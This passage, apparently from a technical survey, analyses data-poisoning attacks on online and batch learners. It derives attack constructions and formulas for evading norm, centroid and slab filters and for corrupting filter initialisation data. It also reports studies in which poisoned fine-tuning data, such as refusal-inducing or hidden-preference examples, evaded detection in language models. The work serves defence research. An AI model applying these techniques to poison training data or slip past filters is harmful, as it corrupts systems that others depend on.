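The argument follows a method that Steinhardt and colleagues published in 2017. For each model θ, they take its largest loss on any example the filter accepts, multiply it by ε, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, and add the model's average loss on clean data. The smallest sum over all models is an upper limit on the damage. This limit is approximate on real data because it assumes that training and test losses are close and that filtering barely changes the clean data.

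Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when an attacker can make a batch learner end with a chosen target model. Training stops where the pulls of all the examples cancel, so the poison must balance the clean data's pull away from the target. With logistic loss, a single poisoned example can pull outwards along the target's direction with a strength of at most about 0.278, the maximum of t/(1 + exp(t)). Dividing the pull of the clean data by this number gives the smallest ε at which the attack can work, and no filter can lower this value.

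In the 100-feature example, with averages at +1 and −1 and no filter, an attacker would need about 2.7 poisoned examples for every clean one to produce the exact reverse of a model of length 1. To produce the model with weight 1 along d and 10 sideways, the attacker would need about 2.2 for every clean one. Against an online learner protected by the slab filter with a reach of 1, the attacker can produce the second model with about 1,800 poisoned examples at the end of the stream, whether a thousand or a billion clean examples came before.

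These thresholds depend on the target's length as well as its direction. Shrinking the sideways model to about a fifth of its size leaves its errors unchanged, but the clean data no longer pulls against it along its own direction. The threshold then drops to zero, and if features can be arbitrarily large, any amount of poison can in principle produce the model. A high threshold for one harmful model therefore doesn't show that every equally harmful model requires as much poison.

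### Well-separated and overlapping classes

The two versions of the 100-feature example resemble real datasets in how far apart their classes are. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, measured the distance between the class averages along the weights of the clean model. It was 6.25 standard deviations for images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and 1.18 for the Enron emails. In the example, the distance is 6.7 standard deviations when the averages are at +1 and −1, and 1.3 when they are at +0.2 and −0.2. Without a filter, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error of a support vector machine by 2.4 percentage points on the digits and by 31.9 on Enron.

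The same study gives a reason to expect the slab to help. For classes with normal distributions along a single axis, Suya and colleagues proved that the best attack places all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range, with the wrong labels. A slab in the hard regime rejects exactly these examples. They also found that widening the permitted range increased the damage on the digits, from 2.4 to 15.6 points when attackers could use pixel values up to ten times the normal maximum.

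Real filters reduce the damage, but less when the classes overlap. On Enron, 3% poison raised the error from 2.9% to 34.8% without a filter, and from 3.2% to 28.8% with a combined centroid and slab filter. On the digits, Suya and colleagues used 10% poison, and the filter cut the increase in error from 7.7 percentage points to 1.0. However, the filter also removed useful clean examples, which doubled the error without poison from 1.2% to 2.4%.

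Steinhardt and colleagues tested the same combination in the most favourable conditions, using the true class averages and setting the thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data. On the digits and on a set of dog and fish photographs, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. Their upper limits for any attack were 7% and 10%. On film reviews from IMDB, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter used the true averages. They attribute the difference to the reviews' 89,527 word features, most of which are irrelevant to whether a review is positive but give the attacker more directions to use.

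All of these figures are overall error rates. The harm from a targeted attack is hard even to measure. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who can only change training labels and wants to change how a single test example is classified. They proved that finding a dataset's robustness to this attack is NP-complete, even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method instead computes lower and upper bounds on this robustness.

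## What the filters achieved on real data streams

The three regimes describe what an attacker can achieve with unlimited time. A real attacker can add only a limited number of examples, and real classes are messier than two round clusters. Wang and Chaudhuri tested the norm, centroid and slab filters on four datasets, each with two classes, in 2019 and again with Jha in 2020. In some tests they also poisoned the initialisation set, but the results below come from tests with clean initialisation sets.

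| Dataset | Features | Initialisation set | Clean stream | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer (tumour records) | 9 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| MNIST (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |
| fashionMNIST (bags and sandals) | 784 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 100 |

The poison equals 1.25% of the clean stream for the two image datasets and 2% for IMDB. For Breast Cancer, it equals 20% of the 400 clean examples, though Wang and Chaudhuri give the figure as 25%. They centred every dataset, scaled the features to lie between −1 and 1, and tried ten thresholds for each filter. The learner started with all weights at zero and went through the stream once, with a learning rate of 0.05 for Breast Cancer and 0.01 for the others.

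### How the attacks chose their examples

All four attacks put the poisoned data at the end of the stream. Three were designed to push the learner toward a target model. Wang and Chaudhuri made this target by training a classifier on separate validation data, flipping the signs of its weights and scaling them to length 1.

The first was the simplistic attack with one change. When the filter would reject an example, the attacker moves it to the nearest point the filter accepts. The greedy attack instead looks one step ahead. Among all accepted examples, it picks the one whose update leaves the model closest to the target. If z = yx and p = 1/(1 + exp(θ·z)), the squared distance after the update is

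‖θ* − θ‖² − 2ηp z·(θ* − θ) + η²p²‖z‖²

The middle term rewards examples that point towards the target, and the last one penalises steps that are too long. The greedy attack can therefore use an example that points somewhat to one side if no better example passes the filter. In practice the two attacks performed similarly.

The third attack comes from Wang and Chaudhuri's 2018 paper and has no target model. It chooses all K examples together so that the final model has a high loss on the validation data. The attacker starts with some set of poisoned examples, calculates how a small change to each would affect the final model, adjusts them all in the most damaging direction, moves them back into the feasible set and repeats. The calculation has to follow each change through every later update. Without weight decay, an update on an example z multiplies the effect of any earlier change by the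 matrix

I − η p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Each later example thus shrinks the effect of earlier poison, but only along its own feature vector. By working backwards from the end of the stream and reusing these products, the attacker can obtain the gradients for all T positions in time proportional to Td², where d is the number of features.

The 2018 paper also changed the attacker's objective, because gradient ascent on the validation loss can get stuck at a model that gives every input the same label. The attacker instead reverses the validation labels and looks for the stream that makes the model fit these false labels best. The paper calls this label inversion.

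The fourth attack, the concentrated attack, comes from Koh and colleagues' work on evading outlier filters. It was designed for batch learners and produces an unordered set of poisoned examples. Wang and Chaudhuri tried the set with all positive labels, all negative labels and an even split. They tested it with the positive examples first, with the negative examples first and in 100 random orders, and kept the best result. The attack was still mostly ineffective. One likely reason is that it relies on many copies of a few examples. In batch learning, each copy adds the same weight to the total loss, but in online gradient descent the updates shrink as the model learns to fit the repeated example.

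### Where in the stream to attack

The 2018 paper compared three ways of choosing which positions in the stream to attack when the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones. The incremental attack repeatedly adjusts whichever example has the largest gradient. The interval attack tries every run of K consecutive examples and keeps the best. Teach-and-reinforce uses part of its budget on the start of the stream and spreads the rest evenly over the remainder. The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage against a semi-online target, while teach-and-reinforce did best in the fully online setting. On most datasets, the best of these attacks also beat two simpler ones, one that flips labels and one that inserts poison designed for a batch learner at random positions.

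The best positions depended on the learning rate. When only the final model mattered, the incremental and interval attacks concentrated on the end of the stream if the rate was constant or fell slowly, and on the start if it fell quickly. Weight decay explains most of this. The learner multiplied its weights by 1 − cη at each step, with c = 0.4, so at a constant rate old poison fades exponentially. In the fast schedule, the rate at step i is η₀/(ci). Poison at step i then moves the model by an amount proportional to 1/i, and later decay multiplies its effect by about (i/T)^η₀. Its final effect is proportional to i^(η₀−1), which favours early positions whenever η₀ is below 1. If η₀ is 0.5, poison at position 10 has ten times the effect of poison at position 1,000. (This leaves out the extra shrinkage from the matrix above.)

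Wang and Chaudhuri suggested that learners should not rely on any single late model, and could instead use, for instance, the average of the models from the second half of the stream. They did not test this, but a rough calculation for the MNIST stream suggests it could help. With a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred poisoned examples at the end can move the last model by at most R, the filter's radius. They can move the average by only about R/80, because most of the 4,050 averaged models come from before the attack. However, an attacker who knew about the averaging would poison the stream earlier, although clean examples would then have time to repair some of the damage.

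### The regimes in practice

The norm filter was the weakest of the three, as the theory predicts. Attacks had little effect at very small radii but succeeded quickly once the radius increased slightly. The centroid filter went through all three regimes as its threshold grew. In the 2019 tests, the slab filter went through all three only on IMDB and stayed strong at every threshold on the other datasets.

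The slab stayed in its hard regime at thresholds that kept 70% to 80% of clean examples, fewer than one might expect for images as easy to tell apart as a 1 and a 7. In the two-class model of the previous section, the widest slab in the hard regime discards twice as many clean examples as a classifier with weights d would get wrong, so keeping 70% to 80% would correspond to an error rate of 10% to 15% for that classifier. A trained classifier does much better on these images because it accounts for how pixels vary together, whereas d uses only the class averages. A slab can therefore discard many clean examples even when the classes are easy to separate.

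In the easy regime, strict thresholds often kept the attackers from getting close to their target because there was too little poison. With the MNIST budget and learning rate, all the poison combined can't move the weights further than the length of the longest accepted example, and the attacker has to undo what the model learned from the clean stream before moving towards the target. To check this explanation, Wang and Chaudhuri raised the learning rate to 1, which multiplies the possible movement by 100. The attackers then came close to the target direction in the easy regime even at strict thresholds. In the hard regime they still failed, and the error rate stayed low. The defender in the first experiment was therefore relying on a small learning rate and a small poison budget, and an attacker can overcome both by sending more examples.

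The low error in the hard regime is weaker evidence about rotation, the weakness that the regimes don't cover, because three of the attacks tried to reverse the model and only the 2018 attack looked for any model with a high loss. The 2018 attack usually did more damage than the simplistic attack, but it was also more likely to settle on a poor local solution.

### Attacking a learner in use

In the fully online tests, where the attacker controlled 10% of the stream, the norm filter again gave the least protection and the slab filter the most. Breast Cancer was the hardest dataset to attack and IMDB the easiest.

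The filters ranked in the same order when the attacker controlled 20% of the stream. The error stayed low with the slab but rose sharply with the norm filter. With the centroid filter, it usually stayed below 20%. The stream had four clean examples for every poisoned one, so an error rate below 20% means fewer than 0.8 mistakes on clean examples per poisoned example, including mistakes the learner would have made anyway.

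One poisoned example can cause less than one mistake or many, depending on how quickly clean examples repair the damage. The proofs for Wang and Chaudhuri's two artificial tasks, one with a single feature and one with 10,000, show how this works. In both tasks, the norm filter's radius and the learning rate are 1.

### At most one mistake per poisoned example

In the first task, each input is 1 or −1 and the correct label is its sign. Flipping the sign of each input labelled −1 turns every clean example into z = 1 and every poisoned one into z = −1. The model has a single weight θ, which starts at zero, and it classifies clean examples correctly whenever θ is positive. A clean example adds 1/(1 + exp(θ)) to the weight, and a poisoned one subtracts 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

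Consider a stretch of the stream during which the weight is zero or negative:

1. A poisoned example must have started the stretch, by pushing the weight down from zero or above. It can't have pushed the weight below −0.5, since it subtracts exactly 0.5 from a weight of zero, and from a higher starting point the result is higher too.
2. During the stretch, each clean example adds at least 0.5 and each poisoned one subtracts at most 0.5.
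3. The first clean example would therefore make the weight positive again, unless the attacker sends more poison. Each additional mistake on a clean example requires at least one additional poisoned example.

So the number of mistakes never exceeds the number of poisoned examples, apart from one possible mistake at the start, when the weight is zero. With one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, this gives the limit of 10%.

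An attacker can reach this limit by sending one poisoned example after each clean one until the budget runs out. The weight then swings between roughly −0.29 and 0.29 and is negative each time a clean example arrives. Spreading the poison evenly over the whole stream achieves nothing, because ten clean examples raise the weight from 0 to 2.26 and a single poisoned one then lowers it only to 1.36. The attacker would need three poisoned examples in a row to bring the weight from 2.26 to below zero.

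### At least five mistakes per poisoned example

In the second task, each clean example has one nonzero feature, chosen at random, whose value equals the label, +1 or −1. The model gets the example right only if that feature's weight is positive. The attacker supplies every eleventh example in the stream. If at least 1,000 weights are zero or positive when the attacker's turn comes, the attacker picks 1,000 of them and sends an example labeled +1 with the value −1/√1000 (about −0.0316) at each of those features. This example has length 1, like the clean ones, so the norm filter accepts it. Otherwise, the attacker sends an example of all zeros, which changes nothing.

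The proof keeps track of the sum of all the weights over a million clean examples, which means 100,000 slots for the attacker:

1. No weight ever falls below −0.0316, because the poison only lowers weights that are zero or positive, and each by at most 0.0316. The sum therefore never falls below −316.
2. Each nonzero poisoned example lowers the sum by at least 15.8. The model never classifies it correctly, so the factor in the update is at least 1/2, and 1,000 × 0.0316 × 1/2 = 15.8.
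3. Each clean example raises the sum by at most 0.508, so ten of them raise it by at most 5.08.
4. The sum starts at zero, so the attacker can have sent nonzero poison in only about 32% of the slots. More than that would have pushed the sum below −316.
5. In the other 68%, fewer than 1,000 of the 10,000 weights were zero or positive. This was also true for the ten clean examples just before the slot, because clean examples never lower a weight. The learner had less than a 10% chance of getting each of them right.

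On average, therefore, the learner misclassifies at least 61% of the million clean examples. Wang and Chaudhuri use rounder numbers and prove that it misclassifies at least half of them with probability above 0.99. Their last step treats the examples in step 5 as independent, but they aren't quite, because the choice of slots depends on the examples. A standard inequality that allows each step in a sequence to depend on earlier ones fixes the proof, and the bound still holds by a wide margin.

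The attacker caused half a million mistakes with 100,000 slots, or five per slot, and didn't need most of the slots. The attacker has the advantage because an example of length 1 can cover many weights. If it covers m weights equally, it lowers the sum by at least √m/2, whereas a clean example adds only about 1/2. A poisoned example therefore outweighs ten clean ones once √m exceeds 10, which means it has to cover more than about 100 weights. The first task has only one weight, and clean and poisoned examples move it at about the same speed.

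A slab filter based on the true class averages would stop this attack. Every clean example in the second task has a slab score of exactly zero, so even a tiny threshold keeps them all, and every nonzero poisoned example falls far outside it. The attacker could still try examples that raise some weights while lowering others.

The real datasets partly follow this pattern. Breast Cancer has nine features and was the hardest to attack. But the number of features can't be the whole explanation, because IMDB has 100 and was easier to attack than the images, which have 784. The images are also much easier to learn. When the classes are far apart, one clean example carries a lot of information about the others, so the learner recovers quickly from a poisoned update. The classes in IMDB overlap more, so each review corrects the model less reliably.

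### Choosing a threshold

Filters also discard clean data. When Wang and Chaudhuri allowed this in their experiments, moderate thresholds that kept 70% or 90% of the examples generally worked best. A threshold that keeps only 10% cuts the MNIST stream from 8,000 images to 800, which leaves little clean data to outweigh any poison that gets through. Keeping 70% leaves 5,600, and the last few thousand examples in a long stream add little to what the model has learned. Very loose thresholds keep everything, including the most damaging poison. On most datasets, though, the slab filter's accuracy stayed high as the threshold grew.

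Wang and Chaudhuri could compare thresholds because they had clean test data. A learner in use has no such data, and recent examples from the stream are a poor substitute. Suppose 20% of them are poisoned. A model that is right about 95% of the clean examples and disagrees with every poisoned label scores 76%. A damaged model that is right about 80% of the clean examples but agrees with every poisoned label scores 84%. A learner that picked its threshold by this score would pick the one that produced the damaged model.

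For the slab, the edge of the hard regime depends only on the two class averages, so the defender can use the initialisation set to calculate the largest threshold that rules out reversal. The defender can then count how many examples in the set that threshold would reject and judge whether the guarantee is worth the lost data. Choosing a threshold that keeps a fixed percentage of the data is simpler, but it doesn't account for where the regimes begin, and it needs enough data to be accurate. With 100 examples, as for Breast Cancer, a threshold meant to keep 90% of clean data will typically be off by about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points with the 5,000 examples for IMDB.

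Bose and colleagues turn the choice into an optimisation problem. For each setting of the learner, they add its expected loss without poison to κ times their guaranteed upper limit on the loss under attack, and average this sum over a collection of related tasks. A defender who expects attacks picks a larger κ. They designed the method for learning rates and weight decay, but the same calculation could in principle compare filter thresholds, since a filter determines which examples the attacker may send.

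When data arrives in large batches, or tasks, the defender may be able to ensure that the first one is clean. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* trains on a clean first task several times with different random seeds, measures an angle each time and uses these measurements to set a threshold for all later tasks. It compared five rules for setting the threshold. The most lenient adds a margin to the largest measurement and raises the fewest false alarms. The strictest uses the 75th percentile and catches the most attacks, but by construction a quarter of the clean measurements lie above it. Repeating the training shows only how much the angle varies between seeds, and the angles for later clean tasks may differ from those for the first by more than that.

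### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

The norm, centroid and slab filters check each example without using the current model. In *Influence Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning*, Seetharaman, Malaviya and colleagues (2022) combined existing filters, which remove some of the poisoned data, with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates how much a single data point changes a result. They tested this defence on several datasets and attacks.

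A simplified version shows what such a defence can add. Suppose the learner has a few trusted examples v, in the flipped form. To a first approximation, an update on a new example z changes the average loss on the trusted examples by

−η p g·z

where g is the average of p_v v, and p_v is close to 1 for trusted examples that the model gets badly wrong. A filter could discard any example for which g·z is negative, because learning from it would raise the trusted loss.

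Unlike the slab's direction d, g changes with the model, which helps against rotation. For example, with trusted examples (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) and model weights (1, 0), g is (0.27, 0), and the filter accepts the poisoned example (0.1, 1), which mainly pushes the model sideways. Once the weights reach (1, 4), the model gets the second trusted example wrong, g becomes (0.39, −0.17), and the filter rejects the same poisoned example. The attacker can still do some damage before then. This version also needs trusted data throughout the stream, and anyone who could poison that data would control g.

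### Tests on larger models

In 2026, Hu and Duan tested a filter on image models that learn a stream of tasks. After each task, the filter computes a score by comparing the last two changes in the model's weights, cancelling out the influence of everything earlier. It raises an alarm if the score is well above its average over recent tasks. The learner then goes back to the model from two tasks earlier, because poison in either of the last two tasks could have raised the score.

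Each of two image datasets was split into 100 tasks, ten of which were poisoned at random. The filter detected all ten attacks, both on a pretrained vision transformer that was learning only a new final layer and on a small network trained from scratch. It kept the transformer's accuracy close to what it would have been without an attack. Without the filter, the transformer's accuracy showed no clear sign of the attacks when they happened, so a defender who watched only accuracy would have missed them.

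The filter's theory covers linear regression with poisoned labels. Its upper bound on the final error grows with K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks, so doubling the number of poisoned tasks can quadruple the error. If nearly every task contains some poison, the filter has to reject almost everything, so Hu and Duan instead rely on a well-chosen penalty for moving far from the previous model.

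Filtering has been harder for language models, although the experiments so far mostly use fixed datasets and narrower attacks. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) trained Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught it to refuse certain requests. The filter removed the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that poison is harder to learn than ordinary data. Removing half the dataset eliminated only 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. Refusals were easier for the model to learn than full answers, so the poison didn't have an unusually high loss.

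*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics problems and tested three text anomaly detectors and a language model as a judge. It set the cutoff to flag 2% of the examples, the true share of poison, which a real defender wouldn't know. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, whereas flagging 2% at random would find two on average. The poisoned examples looked like normal problems and answers, so outlier scores had little to detect. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) likewise found that none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped an attack that hides a preference in ordinary-looking training text.

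## Attacks on the data used to initialise the filter

The guarantees for centroid and slab filters depend on the class averages, so an attacker who can move the averages can weaken the filter before the stream begins. Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that any filter estimated from data can also be attacked this way. In the first version of their paper, from May 2019, Wang and Chaudhuri devised one such attack for each filter and tested both on four datasets. The later version omits these attacks and assumes a clean initialisation set.

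The full attack has two stages:

1. Before the learner starts, the attacker adds k poisoned examples to the n clean ones in the initialisation set, a contamination ratio of α = k/n. The defender computes the class averages from all n + k examples, and the filter then stays fixed.
2. The attacker works out which examples the damaged filter accepts and attacks the stream with them, for instance with the simplistic attack.

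The initialisation set is used only to set up the filter, so the poison from the first stage never trains the classifier. The attacker can therefore use examples that would be useless in the stream, provided they are no longer than R.

### Shortening a class average

A centroid filter enters the easy regime when its threshold τ exceeds the length of the shorter class average. The attack on this filter pulls one average towards the origin:

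minimise ‖μ′‖, where μ′ = (nμ + x₁ + … + x_k) / (n + k) and every ‖x_i‖ ≤ R

Here μ is the clean average of the class, n is the number of clean examples in that class, and x₁ to x_k are the poisoned examples that carry its label. Only their sum matters. It shortens the average most when every poisoned example has the full length R and points directly away from μ, which gives

‖μ′‖ = (‖μ‖ − αR) / (1 + α)

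Once α reaches ‖μ‖/R, the attacker can place the average exactly on the origin. Much less poison is usually enough, because the average only has to become shorter than τ. That happens when

α > (‖μ‖ − τ) / (R + τ)

One class is enough, because a single ball that contains the origin lets the whole simplistic attack through.

### Turning the slab

In the hard regime, the slab filter rules out every target that has less weight than the starting model along d, the difference between the two class averages. The second attack adds poison to both classes so that the estimated direction d′ points as far from d as possible.

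Wang and Chaudhuri divided the poison between the classes in proportion to their numbers of clean examples, so α is the same for both. If v₊ and v₋ are the averages of the poisoned examples in each class, the new direction is

d′ = (d + α(v₊ − v₋)) / (1 + α)

The vector v₊ − v₋ can have any direction and any length up to 2R. The attacker is therefore adding an arrow of length 2αR to d, and the sum turns furthest when the arrow is at right angles to the result. The largest possible angle φ satisfies

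sin φ = 2αR / ‖d‖

If 2αR is greater than ‖d‖, the attacker can point the slab in any direction.

A turned slab still blocks targets, but some are the wrong ones, because it rules out models with less weight along d′ and no longer protects the weight along d. An attacker can then reach targets that lose weight along d and gain a little along d′, all of which the clean slab would have blocked. Turning the slab also shortens both averages somewhat, which lowers the largest threshold that keeps the filter in the hard regime.

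### An example with two features

Suppose the class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each class has 100 clean examples, and R = 3. The attacker can shorten the positive average by adding copies of (−3, 0) labelled +1, and the negative average by adding copies of (3, 0) labelled −1.

To turn the slab with 20 points per class, the attacker uses (−1.8, 2.4) for the positive class and (1.8, −2.4) for the negative class. This moves the averages to (0.53, 0.4) and (−0.53, −0.4). The "safe τ" in the table is the largest threshold that keeps the slab in the hard regime, judged by the contaminated averages.

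| Poisoned points per class | Length of each average after shortening | Slab's safe τ after shortening both | Angle of the turned slab | Slab's safe τ after turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0° | 2 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.31 | 9° | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 17° | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 37° | 0.89 |

With τ = 0.8 and clean averages, a centroid filter prevents any amount of poison in the stream from reversing the classifier. Five poisoned points in one class of the initialisation data leave the filter barely in the hard regime, and a sixth moves it into the easy regime. With ten poisoned points, the ball around the positive average extends 0.16 beyond the origin. At a learning rate of 0.1, the simplistic attack then needs at most about 760 examples to bring a model of (1, 0) within 0.1 of its reverse. With 20 poisoned points, it needs at most about 290.

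Centring the data partly reverses this effect. Ten copies of (−3, 0) shift the average of the whole set to −0.14, and if the defender subtracts that from every example, the positive average rises back to 0.78. The filter is then barely in the easy regime. An attacker can avoid this reversal by poisoning both classes equally, which keeps the overall average at zero but requires twice as many points.

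The turned slab fails differently. Suppose the attacker has added 20 points per class and the defender uses τ = 0.89, which is in the hard regime according to the contaminated averages. An exact reversal is still impossible, because moving from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) would also lower the weight along d′. But the filter accepts examples in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), which is perpendicular to d′. Each example lowers the first weight, the only useful one, and raises the second.

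At a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker who adjusts the length of each example to get the largest step needs 24 examples to push the first weight below zero. If clean examples vary around their class average with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction, the model is by then no better than a coin toss. About 70 poisoned examples raise the error to 79%. The clean slab, at its own largest safe threshold, would have prevented the first weight from ever falling.

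### The contamination experiment

Wang and Chaudhuri tested initialisation sets with contamination ratios of 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 on the Breast Cancer, IMDB, MNIST and fashionMNIST data. At the highest ratio, one point in six is poison. They then attacked the stream with the simplistic attack and measured how the filters performed at different thresholds.

At a ratio of 0.2, the centroid filter failed on three of the four datasets. With the slab filter, at least one threshold still gave high accuracy on every dataset.

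Contamination could do less damage to the centroid filter because, with many features, a threshold that keeps most clean examples is often already in or near the easy regime.

The highest ratio also requires an attacker with a lot of access. It means poisoning 20 tumour records, 200 images in each image dataset and 1,000 film reviews. For IMDB, that is five times as many poisoned examples as the attacker put into the stream. Such an attacker is plausible where the initialisation set is the first batch of outside data, but much less so where it is a few thousand messages that staff have checked by hand.

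### How much the slab's result shows

The result for the slab depends on choosing the threshold with hindsight, which a defender without clean test data can't do.

Requiring only that some threshold rule out reversal is also a weak test. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker shortens both averages with 20 points per class, and the defender tries ten thresholds that keep 10%, 20%, ..., 100% of the clean examples. The strictest slab is still in the hard regime, but the other nine are in the easy one. The strictest threshold therefore still rules out reversal, even though the filter has lost nearly all of its usefulness.

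Wang and Chaudhuri may also not have tested the strongest attack on the slab. The table allows a comparison they did not make, using figures calculated from the example, not experimental results. With 20 points per class, turning the slab lowers the safe threshold from 2 to 0.89, while pulling both class averages inward lowers it to 0.22. Pulling the averages inward has such a large effect because the threshold depends on the product of d and a class average, and the attack shrinks both.

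Slab scores scale with the length of d, so comparing thresholds alone overstates the difference. The slab's largest safe distance falls from 1 to 0.67 after turning d and to 0.33 after shortening it. A fairer measure is the share of clean examples that the widest safe slab keeps. With the standard deviation of 0.3, this share is 99.9% before any attack, 96% after turning d and 13% after shortening it.

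An attacker who can divide the poison unevenly can do even better. If all 40 points are copies of (−3, 0) with the label +1, the positive average crosses the origin to −0.14, and no threshold meets the hard-regime condition. 34 such points are enough to cause this. Centring on the contaminated data would raise the safe threshold back to 0.31, so here too the defender's preprocessing affects which attack is best.

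Shortening is easier to notice, though, because the largest safe threshold then rejects most of the initialisation set. After the turning attack, it rejects about 4% of the clean examples and, in the example, none of the poison. The poisoned points score exactly 0.89, so they lie on the edge of the slab they helped to define. The filter seems to work well, and the defender has no sign that it points 37 degrees away from the right direction.

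The choice of stream attack may also have favoured the slab. The simplistic attack targets the reversed model, which a slab turned by less than 90 degrees can still rule out. Turning the slab makes it vulnerable to oblique targets, such as the one above that needed only 24 examples. An attacker who knew the slab had turned would choose a target to match, but the experiment did not include such an attacker. With 20 poisoned points per class in the example, no threshold, however strict, rules out every model with a negative first weight.

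The experiment therefore shows that the slab can withstand one pair of attacks if the defender happens to choose well. It is better evidence for preferring the slab to the centroid filter than for trusting a slab set up on contaminated data.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) was more pessimistic, also on narrow evidence. It dismissed both filters as not viable because they had failed on IMDB in the work of Steinhardt and colleagues. The filters did badly on IMDB even with the true class averages, so that failure can't show how much of the harm comes from contaminated averages.

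### Separation, dimension and hidden poison

How much contamination a filter can tolerate depends largely on how long the class averages are relative to R. In the earlier 100-feature example, the classes are well separated, with R = 4 and averages at +1 and −1, and the widest safe slab keeps 99.9% of clean examples when there is no contamination. If an attacker shortens both averages, this falls to 96% at a contamination ratio of 0.05, 62% at 0.1 and about 1% at 0.2.

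If the averages are at +0.2 and −0.2 instead, a ratio of 0.05 is enough to move both to the origin or to turn the slab by 90 degrees. The slab then provides no guarantee at any threshold.

Poison of this kind should be easy to spot. Koh and colleagues describe the intuition behind outlier filters, which is that poison that looks like clean data should have little effect on the model, so effective poison has to look different. In the two-feature example, this also holds for the averages. The point (−3, 0) lies 4 away from the clean average of its class, whereas 99% of clean examples lie within 0.91. If the attacker stays within that distance, 20 points shorten the average only from 1 to 0.85, and a centroid filter with τ = 0.8 remains in the hard regime.

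It does not hold for the example with 100 features. In that example, 99% of clean examples lie within 3.5 of their class average, but their deviations point in different directions and mostly cancel in the average. An attacker can place every poisoned point at a distance of 3.5 in the same direction, so that their deviations add up instead. When the averages are at +0.2 and −0.2, a ratio of about 0.06 poisoned to clean points brings an average to the origin, although no single poisoned point is unusually far away. The shared direction could still reveal the poison, but a centroid check does not take direction into account.

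When the averages are at +1 and −1, the same hidden attack needs a ratio of 0.4. Even at 0.2, it leaves the widest safe slab with only 29% of the clean examples. A distance check on the initialisation set therefore helps most when there are few features or the classes are far apart, which is also when the filters work best. The check also needs an average to measure from, and the defender has only the contaminated one unless they replace it with a more robust estimate, such as a median.

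### Tests of other filters since

Work from 2026 has tested corrupted initialisation on other kinds of filter. These filters differ mainly in how strongly a few points can affect the quantity they estimate. If that quantity is an average, k points among n + k can shift it only in proportion to their share of the data, but some other estimates have no such limit.

*WAPP* (2026) studied a web firewall that learns what legitimate input to each field of a website looks like and blocks everything else. The firewall screens incoming requests rather than training examples, but it sets up its rules from the first window of live traffic, with no clean data to start from. One test used 990 legitimate requests to the username field of a deliberately insecure practice application. A rule learned only from these requests blocked all ten attack inputs. When 0.2% of all records were poisoned (about two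 requests), the rule admitted 17% of the attacks on average. It admitted half at 0.5% (about five requests) and all of them at 1%.

This is far more fragile than a class average, probably because the unprotected learner has no minimum frequency for special characters, so a few poisoned requests can get a character onto the permitted list. In a smaller pilot on a username field, the rule continued to accept every legitimate value even when it admitted 90% or more of the attacks, so an operator could not have detected the problem from complaints by blocked users.

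The same study found a problem similar to overlapping classes. Even without poisoning, the rule for a free-text comment field admitted three of the ten attacks, because honest comments contain much of the punctuation that attacks use. The study used small test applications and assumed that the poisoned requests had already passed the existing firewall, so its results show what happens after that firewall has failed.

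In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) compared 11 detectors that learn normal behaviour from sensor readings at a water treatment testbed. They added real attack readings to the supposedly normal training data, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

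| Detector | What it compares a reading with | F1 when trained on clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Density around the 20 nearest training readings | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| Principal components | Main directions of variation in all the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histograms | Frequency of each feature's values | 0.771 | 0.007 |

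Contaminating just 1% of the training data lowered the nearest-neighbour detector's score from 0.848 to about 0.335. This detector rates a new reading using only the five nearest training readings, so an attack looks normal once the attacker has put five similar readings into the training data, however many thousands of honest readings lie elsewhere. The scores of detectors that summarise all the data, as a class average does, changed much less. Several of the best detectors before contamination were among the worst after it, so accuracy on clean data is a poor guide here.

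The test conditions considerably helped the detectors that held up. Ozbek and colleagues did not optimise the poison against any detector, and they mention earlier work in which poisoning did distort detectors based on principal components. They also used clean, labelled validation data to set a new threshold for every contaminated detector. A defender whose initialisation set is corrupt may have no such data, and the same difficulty applies to the slab's best threshold. However, Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random for most detectors, so readings from neighbouring moments of one attack could end up in both the training and the test data. This probably makes the nearest-neighbour detector look worse than it would against a new attack.

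One of their methods added the attack readings that lay closest to the clean average. These readings are less conspicuous and move the average less. In small amounts they were often less harmful than randomly chosen ones, but at 10% they too did severe damage to some detectors that rely on distance or density.

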